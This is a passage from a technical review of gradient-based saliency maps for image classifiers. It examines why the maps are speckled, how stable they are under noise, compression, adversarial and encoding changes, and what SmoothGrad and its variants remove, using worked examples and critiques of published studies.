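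A second score, μFidelity, hardly changed under filtering. It measures whether the map's scores for random groups of pixels match the drop in output from removing those pixels. Muzellec and colleagues discount it because random scattered pixels got 0.31 and random blobs only 0.14. Discounting it is reasonable, since the real gradient map got only 0.39, but it means μFidelity provides no independent confirmation of FORGrad.

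*Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) points out two further limits of FORGrad: it uses the same cut-off for every image, and it can only suppress fine detail. Such a filter could remove from the saliency map both the checkerboard pattern and the grain that the tissue classifier relies on.

### Sharp corners in the model

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) argues the opposite, that the speckle reflects the function the network has learned. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, so a network built from many ReLUs has many corners, and its gradient can jump whenever the input crosses one. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes that the gradient can jump between two pictures that look identical to a person and that the network puts in the same class.

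They measure speckle by a map's expected frequency:

$$\mathrm{EF}\big(e_f(x)\big)=\int \omega\, S_{e_f(x)}(\omega)\,d\omega$$

Here $e_f(x)$ is the saliency map and $S(\omega)$ is the share of its power at spatial frequency $\omega$, averaged over directions. If half the power were at frequency 10 and half at 50, the expected frequency would be 30. The calculation uses each score's rank within the map instead of its raw value, so that a few extreme values do not dominate.

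The paper's main theorem relates this spatial measure to the frequency of the model's output as a function of a pixel's value. Roughly, when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as in most photographs, the model's gradient has more power at high spatial frequencies if its output changes more sharply with pixel values.

The proof replaces the trained network with a kernel method, which computes its output from the similarity $k$ between the input and each training example $x_i$:

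$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)$$

For ReLU networks, $k$ resembles $e^{-|x-x_i|}$, which has a pointed peak where the input $x$ equals the training example $x_i$. Along a row of pixels, the input may go from darker than the example to brighter. Because the peak is pointed, the slope of $k$ with respect to pixel value jumps from positive to negative there. This produces a jump across the image, which contains high spatial frequencies. If the peak were rounded, the slope would change gradually and the map would be smoother.

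The argument depends on images being smooth, and Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes sharp changes such as edges. They also have no proof that the features a network learns are as smooth as its inputs. Without the smoothness assumption, a high expected frequency alone does not show that a model has sharp corners. For example, the checkerboard model $f$ has the most speckled map possible but no sharp transitions.

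The experiments are more convincing. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced ReLU with a rounded version, SoftPlus:

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}(x;\beta)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1+e^{\beta x}\big)$$

A small $\beta$ rounds off ReLU's corner heavily, and the function approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The experiment used otherwise identical convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and two sizes of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with 10 random seeds per dataset. On average, the expected frequency rose with $\beta$ in all four cases. For plain gradients on Imagenette, it was $0.390 \times 10^{-4}$ with ReLU and $0.202 \times 10^{-4}$ with $\beta=0.9$.

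Mehrpanah and colleagues compared equally accurate networks by stopping training at a fixed accuracy, which was only 60 per cent for Imagenette. When they instead trained for about 200 epochs (passes through the data), the smoother networks ended up less accurate, and the relation between $\beta$ and speckle became less clear. Perhaps sharp transitions help a network use fine detail that matters. But they also say that smoothed networks are harder to train, which could explain the lower accuracy too.

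### The explanation gap

If the speckle belongs to the model, a cleaner map describes some other model. For SmoothGrad this is literally true. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the average of signed gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed copy of the model, although averaging absolute values breaks this relation. Mehrpanah and colleagues call such a copy a surrogate, $\tilde f$, and define the explanation gap as the total squared difference between the two gradients:

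$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde f)=\int_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\big\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla\tilde f(x)\big\|_2^2\,dx$$

Many attribution methods do not state their surrogate, so in practice the gap is measured by the change in expected frequency. For the ReLU network on Imagenette, this change was 0.104 for SmoothGrad, 0.097 for Grad-CAM and 0.007 for Integrated Gradients. For the network with $\beta=0.9$, SmoothGrad's gap was only 0.005, because there was little left to smooth.

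The gap can warn that a method has altered the gradient, but it is a poor measure of faithfulness. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so using the gap this way assumes that the plain gradient is faithful, which is the point in dispute. The practical version also ignores position. Shifting the gradient map halfway across the image, with wraparound at the edge, leaves its expected frequency unchanged, so the measured gap would be zero even though the map would highlight the wrong pixels.

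### Randomness from training

Some of the apparent noise comes from chance in training, rather than from pooling or corners. A network starts from random weights and sees its training pictures in random order, so two training runs on the same data produce different networks. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on Imagenette. All reached between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent accuracy, but their gradient maps for the same photograph differed widely. For one picture of a golf ball, the regions that individual networks highlighted barely overlapped with the average over networks, though Woerl and colleagues picked such examples for their variability.

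They measured the effect with a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\|s\|_2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average map over all the networks and $s$ is the standard deviation at each pixel. For ResNet-18 the ratio was 0.59, so the variation between networks was about 70 per cent larger than what they had in common. Starting every network from the same weights raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.83 in a comparison of two groups. The order of the training pictures therefore accounts for much of the variation.

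More elaborate methods did not solve the problem. On Imagenette, SHAP was worse than the plain gradient, with ratios between 0.33 and 0.42 for the three networks tested. Integrated Gradients had ratios between 0.58 and 0.73, and adding SmoothGrad did not improve them. Only Grad-CAM had ratios above 1, from 1.4 to 3.2 when computed at the last convolutional layer. However, its maps have low resolution and sometimes differed enough between networks to suggest different interpretations.

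In smaller networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, extra depth lowered the ratio and extra width raised it. Adding either ReLU or max-pooling lowered it sharply. But VGG19 networks that used SoftPlus, a smooth activation, instead of ReLU still varied about as much as the others. A smooth activation can therefore make each map less noisy without making the maps of different networks agree.

Woerl and colleagues propose training many networks and averaging their maps. The random part of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of networks, so 30 networks improve the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5 times, and 50 about 7 times. Training that many networks takes a lot of compute. A pathologist who wants to know which tissue patterns predict a disease can use the average, because the accidents of one training run are irrelevant to the disease. But a hospital can't use the average to check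 the particular network it has installed. If half the networks rely on a gazelle's horns and half on its legs, for example, the average map highlights both, although no single network uses both.

### How far both accounts can hold

The noise in gradient saliency maps has more than one cause, because several different changes to a network reduce it. Muzellec and colleagues changed how the network shrinks its feature maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues changed only the activation function, so pooling cannot explain their result. Adversarial training, which Kim and colleagues mention as another way to get cleaner maps, changes the learned weights and can leave the architecture unchanged.

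The two accounts also overlap, because the gradient of max-pooling can change abruptly. Suppose two cells in a block have the values 0.50 and 0.49. The gradient is nonzero only for the first, which is correct until the second rises by more than 0.01 and becomes the maximum. The speckle from max-pooling is therefore accurate, but only for very small changes. A strided convolution, by contrast, is linear, so if it gives alternate cells unequal weight, that inequality holds for changes of any size. A grid that comes from striding can therefore be both a product of the architecture and an accurate description of what the model responds to.

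The grid is not evidence of learning, because an untrained network produces it too, but it may still describe the trained network accurately. Similarly, a speck that appears after one training run but not another may describe the first network correctly and still reveal nothing about gazelles.

Ilyas and colleagues used relabelled pictures to show that some patterns people overlook do matter to predictions. But a given speck in a gradient map need not reflect such a pattern. A network can depend on fine texture while most of the specks in its map come from max-pooling. Neither expected frequency nor a low-pass filter can separate the two, because both distinguish details by how fine they are, not by what produced them.

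Neither account fits vision transformers well. These networks cut an image into patches and do not use max-pooling. FORGrad helped them less, as one would expect if pooling were the main cause of noise in other networks. But their maps still contain high-frequency artefacts, and *DAVE* (2026) includes an averaging step to suppress them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) also describes a fine texture in the gradient maps of Swin, a transformer that processes images in local windows. The texture lines up with those windows, which suggests that the architecture causes it, though the paper reports this as a visual impression, not a measurement. The theory about sharp corners predicts more speckle from a transformer with ReLU than from one with GELU, a smoother activation function, but Mehrpanah and colleagues measured a slightly lower expected frequency with ReLU (0.239) than with GELU (0.248).

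## How much do explanations change when the input is disturbed?

The sharp corners that may cause speckle in a gradient map can also make the map change abruptly when the input changes slightly. A doctor who sees one region highlighted in a scan, and a different region in a copy that looks identical, can't tell which to examine. Researchers measure this change by disturbing an input, computing a second map and comparing it with the first, and the result depends heavily on how they compare the two.

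### Measures of stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the map $M$ by the change in the input, and take the largest ratio they can find within a distance $\epsilon$ of the input $x$:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|M(x')-M(x)\|_2}{\|x'-x\|_2}$$

This is the local Lipschitz estimate. No particular value counts as good, so it only serves to compare methods.

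Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division and call the result max-sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|M(x')-M(x)\|$$

If a map changes abruptly between two nearly identical inputs, the Lipschitz ratio can grow without limit, but max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the map's scores do. Yeh and colleagues estimate max-sensitivity from randomly chosen points near $x$. This takes little compute, but in an image with thousands of pixels, a random sample will probably miss the point where the map changes most, so the estimate may be well below the true maximum.

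Other measures compare the two maps without regard to the size of the disturbance:

- Rank correlation compares the order of the scores. It is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.
- Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring elements that the two maps have in common.
- Cosine similarity is 1 if one map is a positive multiple of the other.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and spatial pattern, and is 1 for identical maps.

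### A function with an unstable map

A function of two inputs shows how far these measures can disagree:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+0.05\sin(40\,x_2)$$

Its plain gradient map is $(1,\;2\cos(40x_2))$. At $x_2=0$ the map is (1, 2), so the output is twice as sensitive to $x_2$ as to $x_1$. When $x_2$ rises by 0.039, the output rises by only 0.05, but the map becomes (1, 0) and the ranking reverses. When $x_2$ rises by 0.079, the output returns to its original value and the map is (1, −2). The table compares these maps with the one at $x_2=0$. The last column uses absolute values, as many published saliency maps do.

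| Measure | $x_2=0.039$: (1, 0) | $x_2=0.079$: (1, −2) | $x_2=0.079$, absolute: (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.45 | −0.60 | 1 |
| Rank correlation | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Judging by cosine similarity, the maps still have something in common after the shorter move, but their rank correlation is the lowest possible. After the longer move, the map has changed completely if the signs are kept and not at all if they are dropped. Within a radius of 0.1 around $x_2=0$, the signed map has a max-sensitivity of 4 and a local Lipschitz estimate of about 58.

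### Curvature

A gradient map consists of slopes, and curvature is how fast those slopes change as the input changes. Taking a derivative amplifies a fine ripple, and taking a second derivative amplifies it further. In the example, the ripple moves the output by at most 0.05, but its slope reaches 2 and its curvature reaches 80.

With many inputs, the curvatures form a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian, $H$. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, use it to approximate the effect of a small disturbance $\delta$ on the gradient of a score $S$:

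$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta$$

A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient map never changes. For a slightly more complex model, $S=g(w^\top x)$, where $g$ is a curved function, Ghorbani and colleagues show that every score changes by the proportion

$$\frac{w^\top\delta\;g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}.$$

Random changes to the pixels mostly cancel in $w^\top\delta$, as they did for the feature that sums 10,000 pixels, but changes whose signs match those of the weights add up. With 150,000 input values and weights of equal size, matching the signs typically changes $w^\top\delta$ almost 400 times as much as random changes of the same size. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that saliency maps of large images are easier to disturb.

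However, the formula explains less than they suggest. Every pixel's value changes by the same proportion, so the whole map becomes stronger or weaker but the pixels keep their ranking. For the ranking to change, a model needs several units that respond to different combinations of pixels, with responses that curve by different amounts.

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) describes the same cause geometrically. Someone walking along a hillside's contour line stays at the same height, but the uphill direction turns as the line bends. Similarly, an input can move along a surface where the network's output is constant, while the gradient, which is always perpendicular to the surface, turns as the surface bends. If the surface bends like a circle of radius 0.01, moving 0.01 along it turns the gradient by about 57 degrees.

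They prove a limit on this turning for networks with SoftPlus units, the rounded version of ReLU. If $n(x)$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then for two nearby inputs $p$ and $p_0$ with the same output,

$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta C\,d(p,p_0).$$

Here $d$ is the distance along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's largest curvature, $\beta$ sets how sharp the SoftPlus corner is, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The bound is looser for sharper corners, and Dombrowski and colleagues propose rounding them off as one remedy. Because the bound is only an upper limit, it doesn't determine how much a given network's map actually changes.

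In a ReLU network, all the curvature lies at the borders between linear regions, where the gradient map jumps. A network that outputs the larger of two inputs, as max-pooling does, has the map (1, 0) at (0.500, 0.499) and (0, 1) at (0.500, 0.501). These inputs are 0.002 apart and their outputs differ by 0.001, but the maps differ by $\sqrt2$. Dividing the change in the map by the change in the input gives a Lipschitz ratio of about 700. The ratio grows without limit as the two points approach the border from opposite sides.

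### Random noise

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added Gaussian noise to a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and compared the maps from several attribution methods. The classifier's probability for the digit barely changed, but the maps changed considerably, and those from LIME and occlusion changed most. LIME uses random sampling, so some of its variation would probably appear even without noise in the image.

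Another experiment used a search to find the small disturbance that would change the explanation most, instead of adding random noise. For one photograph of a dog, a ResNet gave the class "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after it. The two versions of the photograph looked almost the same, but their gradient maps were clearly different. The search took too much computation to repeat on many large photographs, so this example can't show how common such cases are.

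In a larger test with random noise, Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly, and moved each pixel value up or down at random by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 after the change. This held for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which is related to LRP and measures relevance against a reference input.

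An overlap of 30 per cent is well above chance. An image for such a network has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share only about 2 per cent of their top 1,000. Ghorbani and colleagues also measured how far the map's centre of mass moved, and found that random noise shifted it little. The maps kept their overall shape and changed only locally. A doctor who uses the brightest spot to place a biopsy needle would notice these changes, but someone who only wants to know whether the network used the dog or the sofa might not.

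### Compression, contrast and speckle in medical images

Real images contain other disturbances besides Gaussian noise. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on eight networks, using images of skin lesions, retinas and chests. They reduced the contrast, applied JPEG compression or added speckle, a grainy noise that comes from sensors. They also searched for adversarial changes of at most 2 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale that altered the map but not the predicted class.

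Besides SSIM and distance, they used their own measure, called agreement. They average each score with its neighbours in a 3 × 3 square, then scale each map to sum to 1. Agreement is 1 minus a standard measure of the difference between the two resulting distributions. Because of the averaging, two maps that highlight adjacent pixels count as similar. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on skin lesions, in the order agreement / SSIM / distance. Higher agreement, higher SSIM and lower distance all mean more stable maps. Grad-CAM++ is a later version of Grad-CAM.

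| Disturbance | Accuracy | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.91 | 0.62 / 0.53 / 50.1 | 0.78 / 0.62 / 9.5 |
| Lower contrast | 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.95 / 9.3 | 0.77 / 0.62 / 9.5 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.83 / 0.78 / 25.9 | 0.77 / 0.61 / 9.6 |
| Speckle | 0.73 | 0.83 / 0.78 / 25.3 | 0.75 / 0.61 / 9.6 |

Under JPEG compression, Grad-CAM++ is more stable than SmoothGrad by agreement and SSIM, but much less stable by distance, possibly because it gives high scores to large areas, so small changes add up to a large distance.

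Repetto and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can change substantially even when predictions do not. This is plausible for lower contrast, which only reduced the network's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.90. But JPEG compression and speckle reduced it to 0.77 and 0.73, so its predictions must have changed for many images. For those images, a map that changed might be a better explanation than one that didn't.

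SmoothGrad's SSIM is 0.61 or 0.62 whether the disturbance hardly affects the network or lowers its accuracy by 18 points. This may be because much of the measured change comes from SmoothGrad's own random noise, which would make even two maps of the same undisturbed image differ somewhat. Comparing two such maps would show how much of the change comes from the noise.

A single measure can be misleading, as it is for the plain gradient. Under adversarial changes, the gradient's maps had an agreement of 0.75 but an SSIM of only 0.29. Repetto and colleagues take the high agreement as a sign that the maps' overall structure survived. However, averaging over neighbours also evens out speckle. By a rough calculation, two maps of independent Gaussian noise, with negative scores set to zero as in this study, would have an agreement of about 0.9. An agreement of 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that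 anything survived.

Adversarial changes are the worst case only among disturbances of the same size. JPEG compression can alter pixels by more, and it had a larger effect on maps from AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. For a vision transformer trained on the skin images, these maps kept an SSIM of 0.95 under the adversarial change but only 0.76 under JPEG compression.

### Changes designed to move the map

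Ghorbani and colleagues also searched for small changes to the input that alter the map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. These changes altered the map much more than random noise of the same size. In one example, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

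For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction in input space that changes the saliency map fastest with the direction that changes the prediction fastest. The two were often nearly perpendicular, which helps explain how the map can change while the prediction stays the same. A network whose predictions are stable under small disturbances can still have unstable maps.

Dombrowski and colleagues went further and chose in advance what the map should look like. For instance, they altered a photograph of a dog until its map resembled the map for a photograph of a cat. They tested 100 images for each of six attribution methods on VGG-16, a convolutional network. The predicted class always stayed the same, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. Results were similar on three other networks.

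Such disturbances are very unlikely to arise by chance, so they are little help in estimating how often a map will mislead someone using ordinary images. They matter more when someone has a motive to create them, such as a company that wants its classifier to pass an inspection. They also show that two pictures can look the same and get the same prediction but have different maps.

### Changing the encoding

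The disturbances so far change the picture. A map can also change when the picture stays the same and only the numbers that represent it change. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, demonstrated this with two networks for MNIST digits. One used pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other used values from −1 to 0. In general, if every input $x$ becomes $x+m$, where $m$ is a fixed image, one can adjust the constants $b$ in the first layer to compensate:

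$$w^\top(x+m)+(b-w^\top m)=w^\top x+b$$

Everything after this step is the same, so the two networks give the same output for every digit. Their gradients are also the same, but their gradient × input scores differ. Suppose a white pixel and a black pixel both have a derivative of 3. If white is encoded as 1 and black as 0, their scores are 3 and 0. If white is encoded as 0 and black as −1, their scores are 0 and −3, so all the importance moves from the white pixel to the black one.

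LRP maps change in the same way, as do Integrated Gradients maps with a baseline of zero. SmoothGrad maps change only if the method being averaged produces maps that change. Kindermans and colleagues could even make a checkered pattern appear in the map of a digit by using that pattern as $m$. They propose that saliency methods should satisfy input invariance, which means that a map should respond to a transformation of the input only as much as the model does.

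Integrated Gradients produces different maps for the two encodings because a baseline of zero is a black image in the first and a white image in the second. The maps should differ, since they compare the digit with different images, so "unreliable" is not quite the right word for this behavior. Adding $m$ to both the input and the baseline leaves the map exactly the same for any $m$. The practical danger is that software often defaults to a baseline of zero, and its user may not know what image that is.

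Plain gradients have a similar weakness when the units change. In the investment formula from Ancona and colleagues, an extra dollar in the second investment returns 10 dollars, so an extra cent returns 0.10 dollars. If someone enters the second investment in cents, the gradient map changes from (1.05, 10) to (1.05, 0.10), which reverses the ranking of the two investments. Gradient × input still attributes 10,000 dollars to the second investment. Plain gradients are therefore unaffected by a shift but change with the units of one input, while the reverse is true of gradient × input.

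### A colour code for heartbeats

A new encoding can also change what a network learns if the network is trained on the re-encoded data. Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, studied this with electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity as a curve. If one part of the heartbeat, the QT interval, is too long for the patient's heart rate, the patient is at risk of dangerous heart rhythms. The researchers trained one ResNet-18 on black-and-white pictures of single heartbeats and another on the same pictures with the area under this interval coloured by risk. They tested both on recordings from people with epilepsy.

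The colours made the maps more stable. The table gives the median cosine similarity of maps under small disturbances, for 125 heartbeats from the 17 people at risk on their first visit.

| Method | Black and white | Coloured |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Occlusion | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| LRP | 0.008 | 0.006 |

Occlusion was among the least stable methods on noisy digits in 2018, but here it was almost perfectly stable. Different patch sizes or measures could explain this, so the ranking of methods from one study may not hold in another. Grad-CAM was also almost perfectly stable, but its faithfulness score was 0.003, so its maps had almost no relation to how the network responded to changes in the picture.

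Hutchinson and colleagues write that the colours add no information, because one can compute them from the signal. That is true of the full recording but perhaps not of the pictures. The colours depend on heart rate, which one normally measures from the time between beats, and each picture shows only one beat. Even if the network could work out the heart rate from the curve, it wouldn't need to, because the colours already encode the risk rule that determined the labels.

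The two networks also differ greatly in quality. The coloured version had an AUC of 0.90, against 0.72 for the black-and-white version. AUC is the chance that a network ranks a random at-risk heartbeat above a random safe one. To reduce this problem, Hutchinson and colleagues looked at the 20 heartbeats that both networks classified correctly. The gain in stability remained for six of seven methods, but the gain in faithfulness disappeared.

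Data from a second visit gave almost the same results, but they came largely from the same people, only seven of whom were at risk. The experiment is fair evidence that the encoding affects stability, at least for these two networks. It can't distinguish the effect of medically meaningful colours from the effect of using any colours at all. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest testing an arbitrary colour scheme to separate the two effects.

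### Should a map be more stable than the model?

Most of these studies treat an unstable map as a defect. Nielsen and colleagues expect similar inputs to have similar maps unless the prediction changes drastically, and so do Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues in *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models* (2022). The sine function fails this test, since its output changes by 0.05 while its map reverses. But its gradient map is correct at every point. The map reverses because the way the output depends on $x_2$ changes, which can happen even when the output stays nearly constant.

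Ghorbani and colleagues accept this about their own results, writing that the maps correctly describe the network's sensitivity at both inputs and that the network itself is fragile. On this view, a method that gave the same map for both inputs would fail to show how the network's sensitivity differs between them. The input invariance of Kindermans and colleagues fits this position because it requires a map to be as stable as the model, but no more stable.

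Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable a saliency map should be depends on its purpose. They imagine a classifier that responds both to the object in a picture and to background noise, and the noise that matters differs from picture to picture. Someone debugging the classifier needs the map to show this noise, because it affects the output. But someone who wants to learn about the objects needs a map of what the classifier uses consistently across similar pictures, so they argue that this map may have to be more stable than the model.

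This dispute is partly about what size of input change matters. If $x_2$ in the sine example is a sensor reading that may drift by 0.001, an engineer should use the map (1, 2). If both inputs may vary by 0.5, $x_1$ can move the output by 0.5, while $x_2$ can never move it by more than 0.1. So $x_1$ matters more for changes of this size, wherever $x_2$ starts. A map that specifies the size of the change can be both stable and accurate, though it measures something different from the plain gradient.

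Yeh and colleagues point out that stability should be pursued only up to a point. A method that gives the same map for every input, whatever the model does, has the lowest possible max-sensitivity. Such a map can be right for a linear model, whose gradient is constant. For any other model, a method can always gain stability by ignoring differences between inputs, including those that change what the model relies on.

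## What does smoothing take out of an explanation?

SmoothGrad gains stability by ignoring some of the differences between nearby inputs, and one can work out exactly which ones. It averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Taking the average first and the gradient afterwards gives the same result, so with enough copies the map is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\nabla f_\sigma(x),\qquad f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

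Here $f$ is the model's score for one class, and $f_\sigma$ is a blurred version of $f$ whose value at $x$ is the average of $f$ around $x$. SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of $f_\sigma$. How well this gradient describes $f$ depends on what the blurring removed.

The same average can be written without any gradients. Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian noise that Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, use in their proofs, gives

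$$\frac{\partial f_\sigma(x)}{\partial x_i}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon_i\,f(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best-fit line through the scores of the noisy copies, plotted against the noise in pixel $i$. A SmoothGrad score therefore measures the trend in the output as the pixel gets brighter or darker by about $\sigma$. If the output rises by the same amount whether the pixel gets brighter or darker, the trend is zero, however large the rise.

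### A filter on brightness

Suppose the output varies with one pixel's value as a wave, $\sin(2\pi\omega x)$, which completes $\omega$ cycles per unit of brightness. Taking the gradient multiplies the height of the wave by $2\pi\omega$, and averaging over the noise multiplies it by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$. Together they multiply it by

$$2\pi\omega\,e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}.$$

Mehrpanah and colleagues call this a band-pass filter because it favours a middle range of frequencies. Slow waves contribute little because their slope is small, and smoothing averages out the fast ones. The factor is largest at $\omega=1/(2\pi\sigma)$. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the peak is at about 1.6 cycles from black to white. Compared with the plain gradient, however, SmoothGrad weakens every wave, especially the fast ones.

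SmoothGrad adds noise to every pixel at once, so for a wave that depends on several pixels, $\omega^2$ in the exponent becomes the sum of the squared frequencies across those pixels. Smoothing can therefore remove a dependence that varies slowly with each pixel if it involves thousands of pixels, as it did for the function $\sin(x_1+\dots+x_n)$.

The ripple in $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+0.05\sin(40x_2)$ involves only $x_2$. At $x_2=0$ the plain gradient map is (1, 2). SmoothGrad leaves the first score at 1 and changes the second to

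$$2\,e^{-(40\sigma)^2/2}.$$

This is 1.45 at $\sigma=0.02$ and less than 0.001 at $\sigma=0.1$. The two inputs swap ranks at a smoothing scale of about 0.029. The map also becomes very stable. Its max-sensitivity within a radius of 0.1 falls from 4 without smoothing to about 0.001 with $\sigma=0.1$.

Each ranking is right for changes of a different size, but someone who sees only one of these maps, without its $\sigma$, can't tell which size it applies to.

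### Artefacts and evidence

Smoothing sometimes removes unimportant detail from an explanation. For the network that outputs the larger of two pixel values, the gradient map jumps from (1, 0) at (0.500, 0.499) to (0, 1) at (0.500, 0.501). With $\sigma=0.1$, the SmoothGrad maps at these points are (0.503, 0.497) and (0.497, 0.503). These nearly identical maps are a fair description of a network that treats both pixels alike.

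Smoothing can also remove what the model relies on. Suppose a stain turns diseased cells one exact shade of grey, $c$, and a classifier's score for the disease depends on how closely a pixel matches it:

$$f(x)=e^{-(x-c)^2/(2\cdot 0.02^2)}$$

For a pixel 0.02 brighter than $c$, the slope has a magnitude of about 30. SmoothGrad with $\sigma=0.15$, in the middle of the range that Smilkov and colleagues preferred, reduces this to 0.11. If another pixel has a linear effect with a slope of 1, the plain gradient scores the stained pixel about 30 times as high as that pixel, while SmoothGrad scores it about one-ninth as high.

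The narrow peak's effect on the map depends only on its width relative to $\sigma$, so the calculation would be the same if the peak were an accident of training with no connection to the disease. A clean SmoothGrad map therefore can't show that the speckle in the plain gradient was an artefact, because smoothing would have removed it either way.

### Contradictory maps from squared gradients

Some researchers average the squares of the gradients, so that positive and negative slopes can't cancel. Mehrpanah and colleagues show maps from this method, SmoothGrad-Squared, for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. The maps for a single photograph change visibly with the smoothing scale. To explain this, they derive the formula

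$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla f(x+\varepsilon))^2\big]\;\propto\;\int \omega^2\,S_f(\omega)\,e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}\,d\omega,$$

where $S_f(\omega)$ is the power of the model's output at frequency $\omega$. According to this formula, any wave disappears from the map if $\sigma$ is large enough. They use it to prove that a pixel with a fine dependence can rank above one with a coarse dependence at a small $\sigma$ and below it at a large one.

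The formula fails for a single sine wave. If $f(x)=\sin(kx)$, the squared gradient is $k^2\cos^2(kx)$, and its average over the noise is

$$\frac{k^2}{2}\Big(1+e^{-2k^2\sigma^2}\cos(2kx)\Big).$$

As $\sigma$ grows, this tends to $k^2/2$, not to zero. The fine wave never disappears, and the faster it is, the higher it scores.

The mistake is in the appendix, where the derivation replaces the average of the squared gradient with the total power of a moving average of the gradient. These are different quantities, since the average of the squared gradient weights each squared slope by the probability of the noise that leads to it. A moving average suppresses fast waves, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares the slopes before averaging them, so they can't cancel. The filter for ordinary SmoothGrad doesn't depend on this step and is correct.

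Without the formula, the proof that maps can contradict each other also fails, but its conclusion is still true. Take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+0.05\sin(40x_2)$ again, this time at $x_2=0.039$, the top of the ripple, where the plain gradient map is (1, 0). The average squared gradient for $x_2$ is now

$$2\big(1-e^{-3200\sigma^2}\big),$$

which passes 1 at a smoothing scale of about 0.015 and then approaches 2. The input $x_2$ rises from no importance to first place. This is the reverse of what the paper's formula predicts, since more smoothing makes the fine dependence more prominent.

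The table compares the scores three methods give to $x_2$ at $x_2=0$. VarGrad is the variance of the gradient over the noisy copies, which equals the average squared gradient minus the square of the SmoothGrad score. At every $\sigma$, $x_1$ scores 1 under both SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, and 0 under VarGrad.

| Smoothing scale | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
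| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1.45 | 2.56 | 0.45 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 2.11 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.0007 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With the same model and the same noise at $\sigma=0.1$, SmoothGrad attributes the output only to $x_1$, SmoothGrad-Squared ranks $x_2$ first, and VarGrad attributes the output only to $x_2$. A paper that reports only that it "averaged gradients over noisy inputs" could have used any of the three.

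### A standard scale and an average over scales

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose a standard scale so that users don't choose $\sigma$ by eye. They measure how well the filter matches the frequencies in the model's output and choose the $\sigma$ with the best match. For Gaussian noise, their measure is proportional to $\sigma^{5/2}$ times the average squared gradient. For a single sine wave, this average levels off at $k^2/2$ as $\sigma$ increases, so the measure keeps growing and no $\sigma$ is best.

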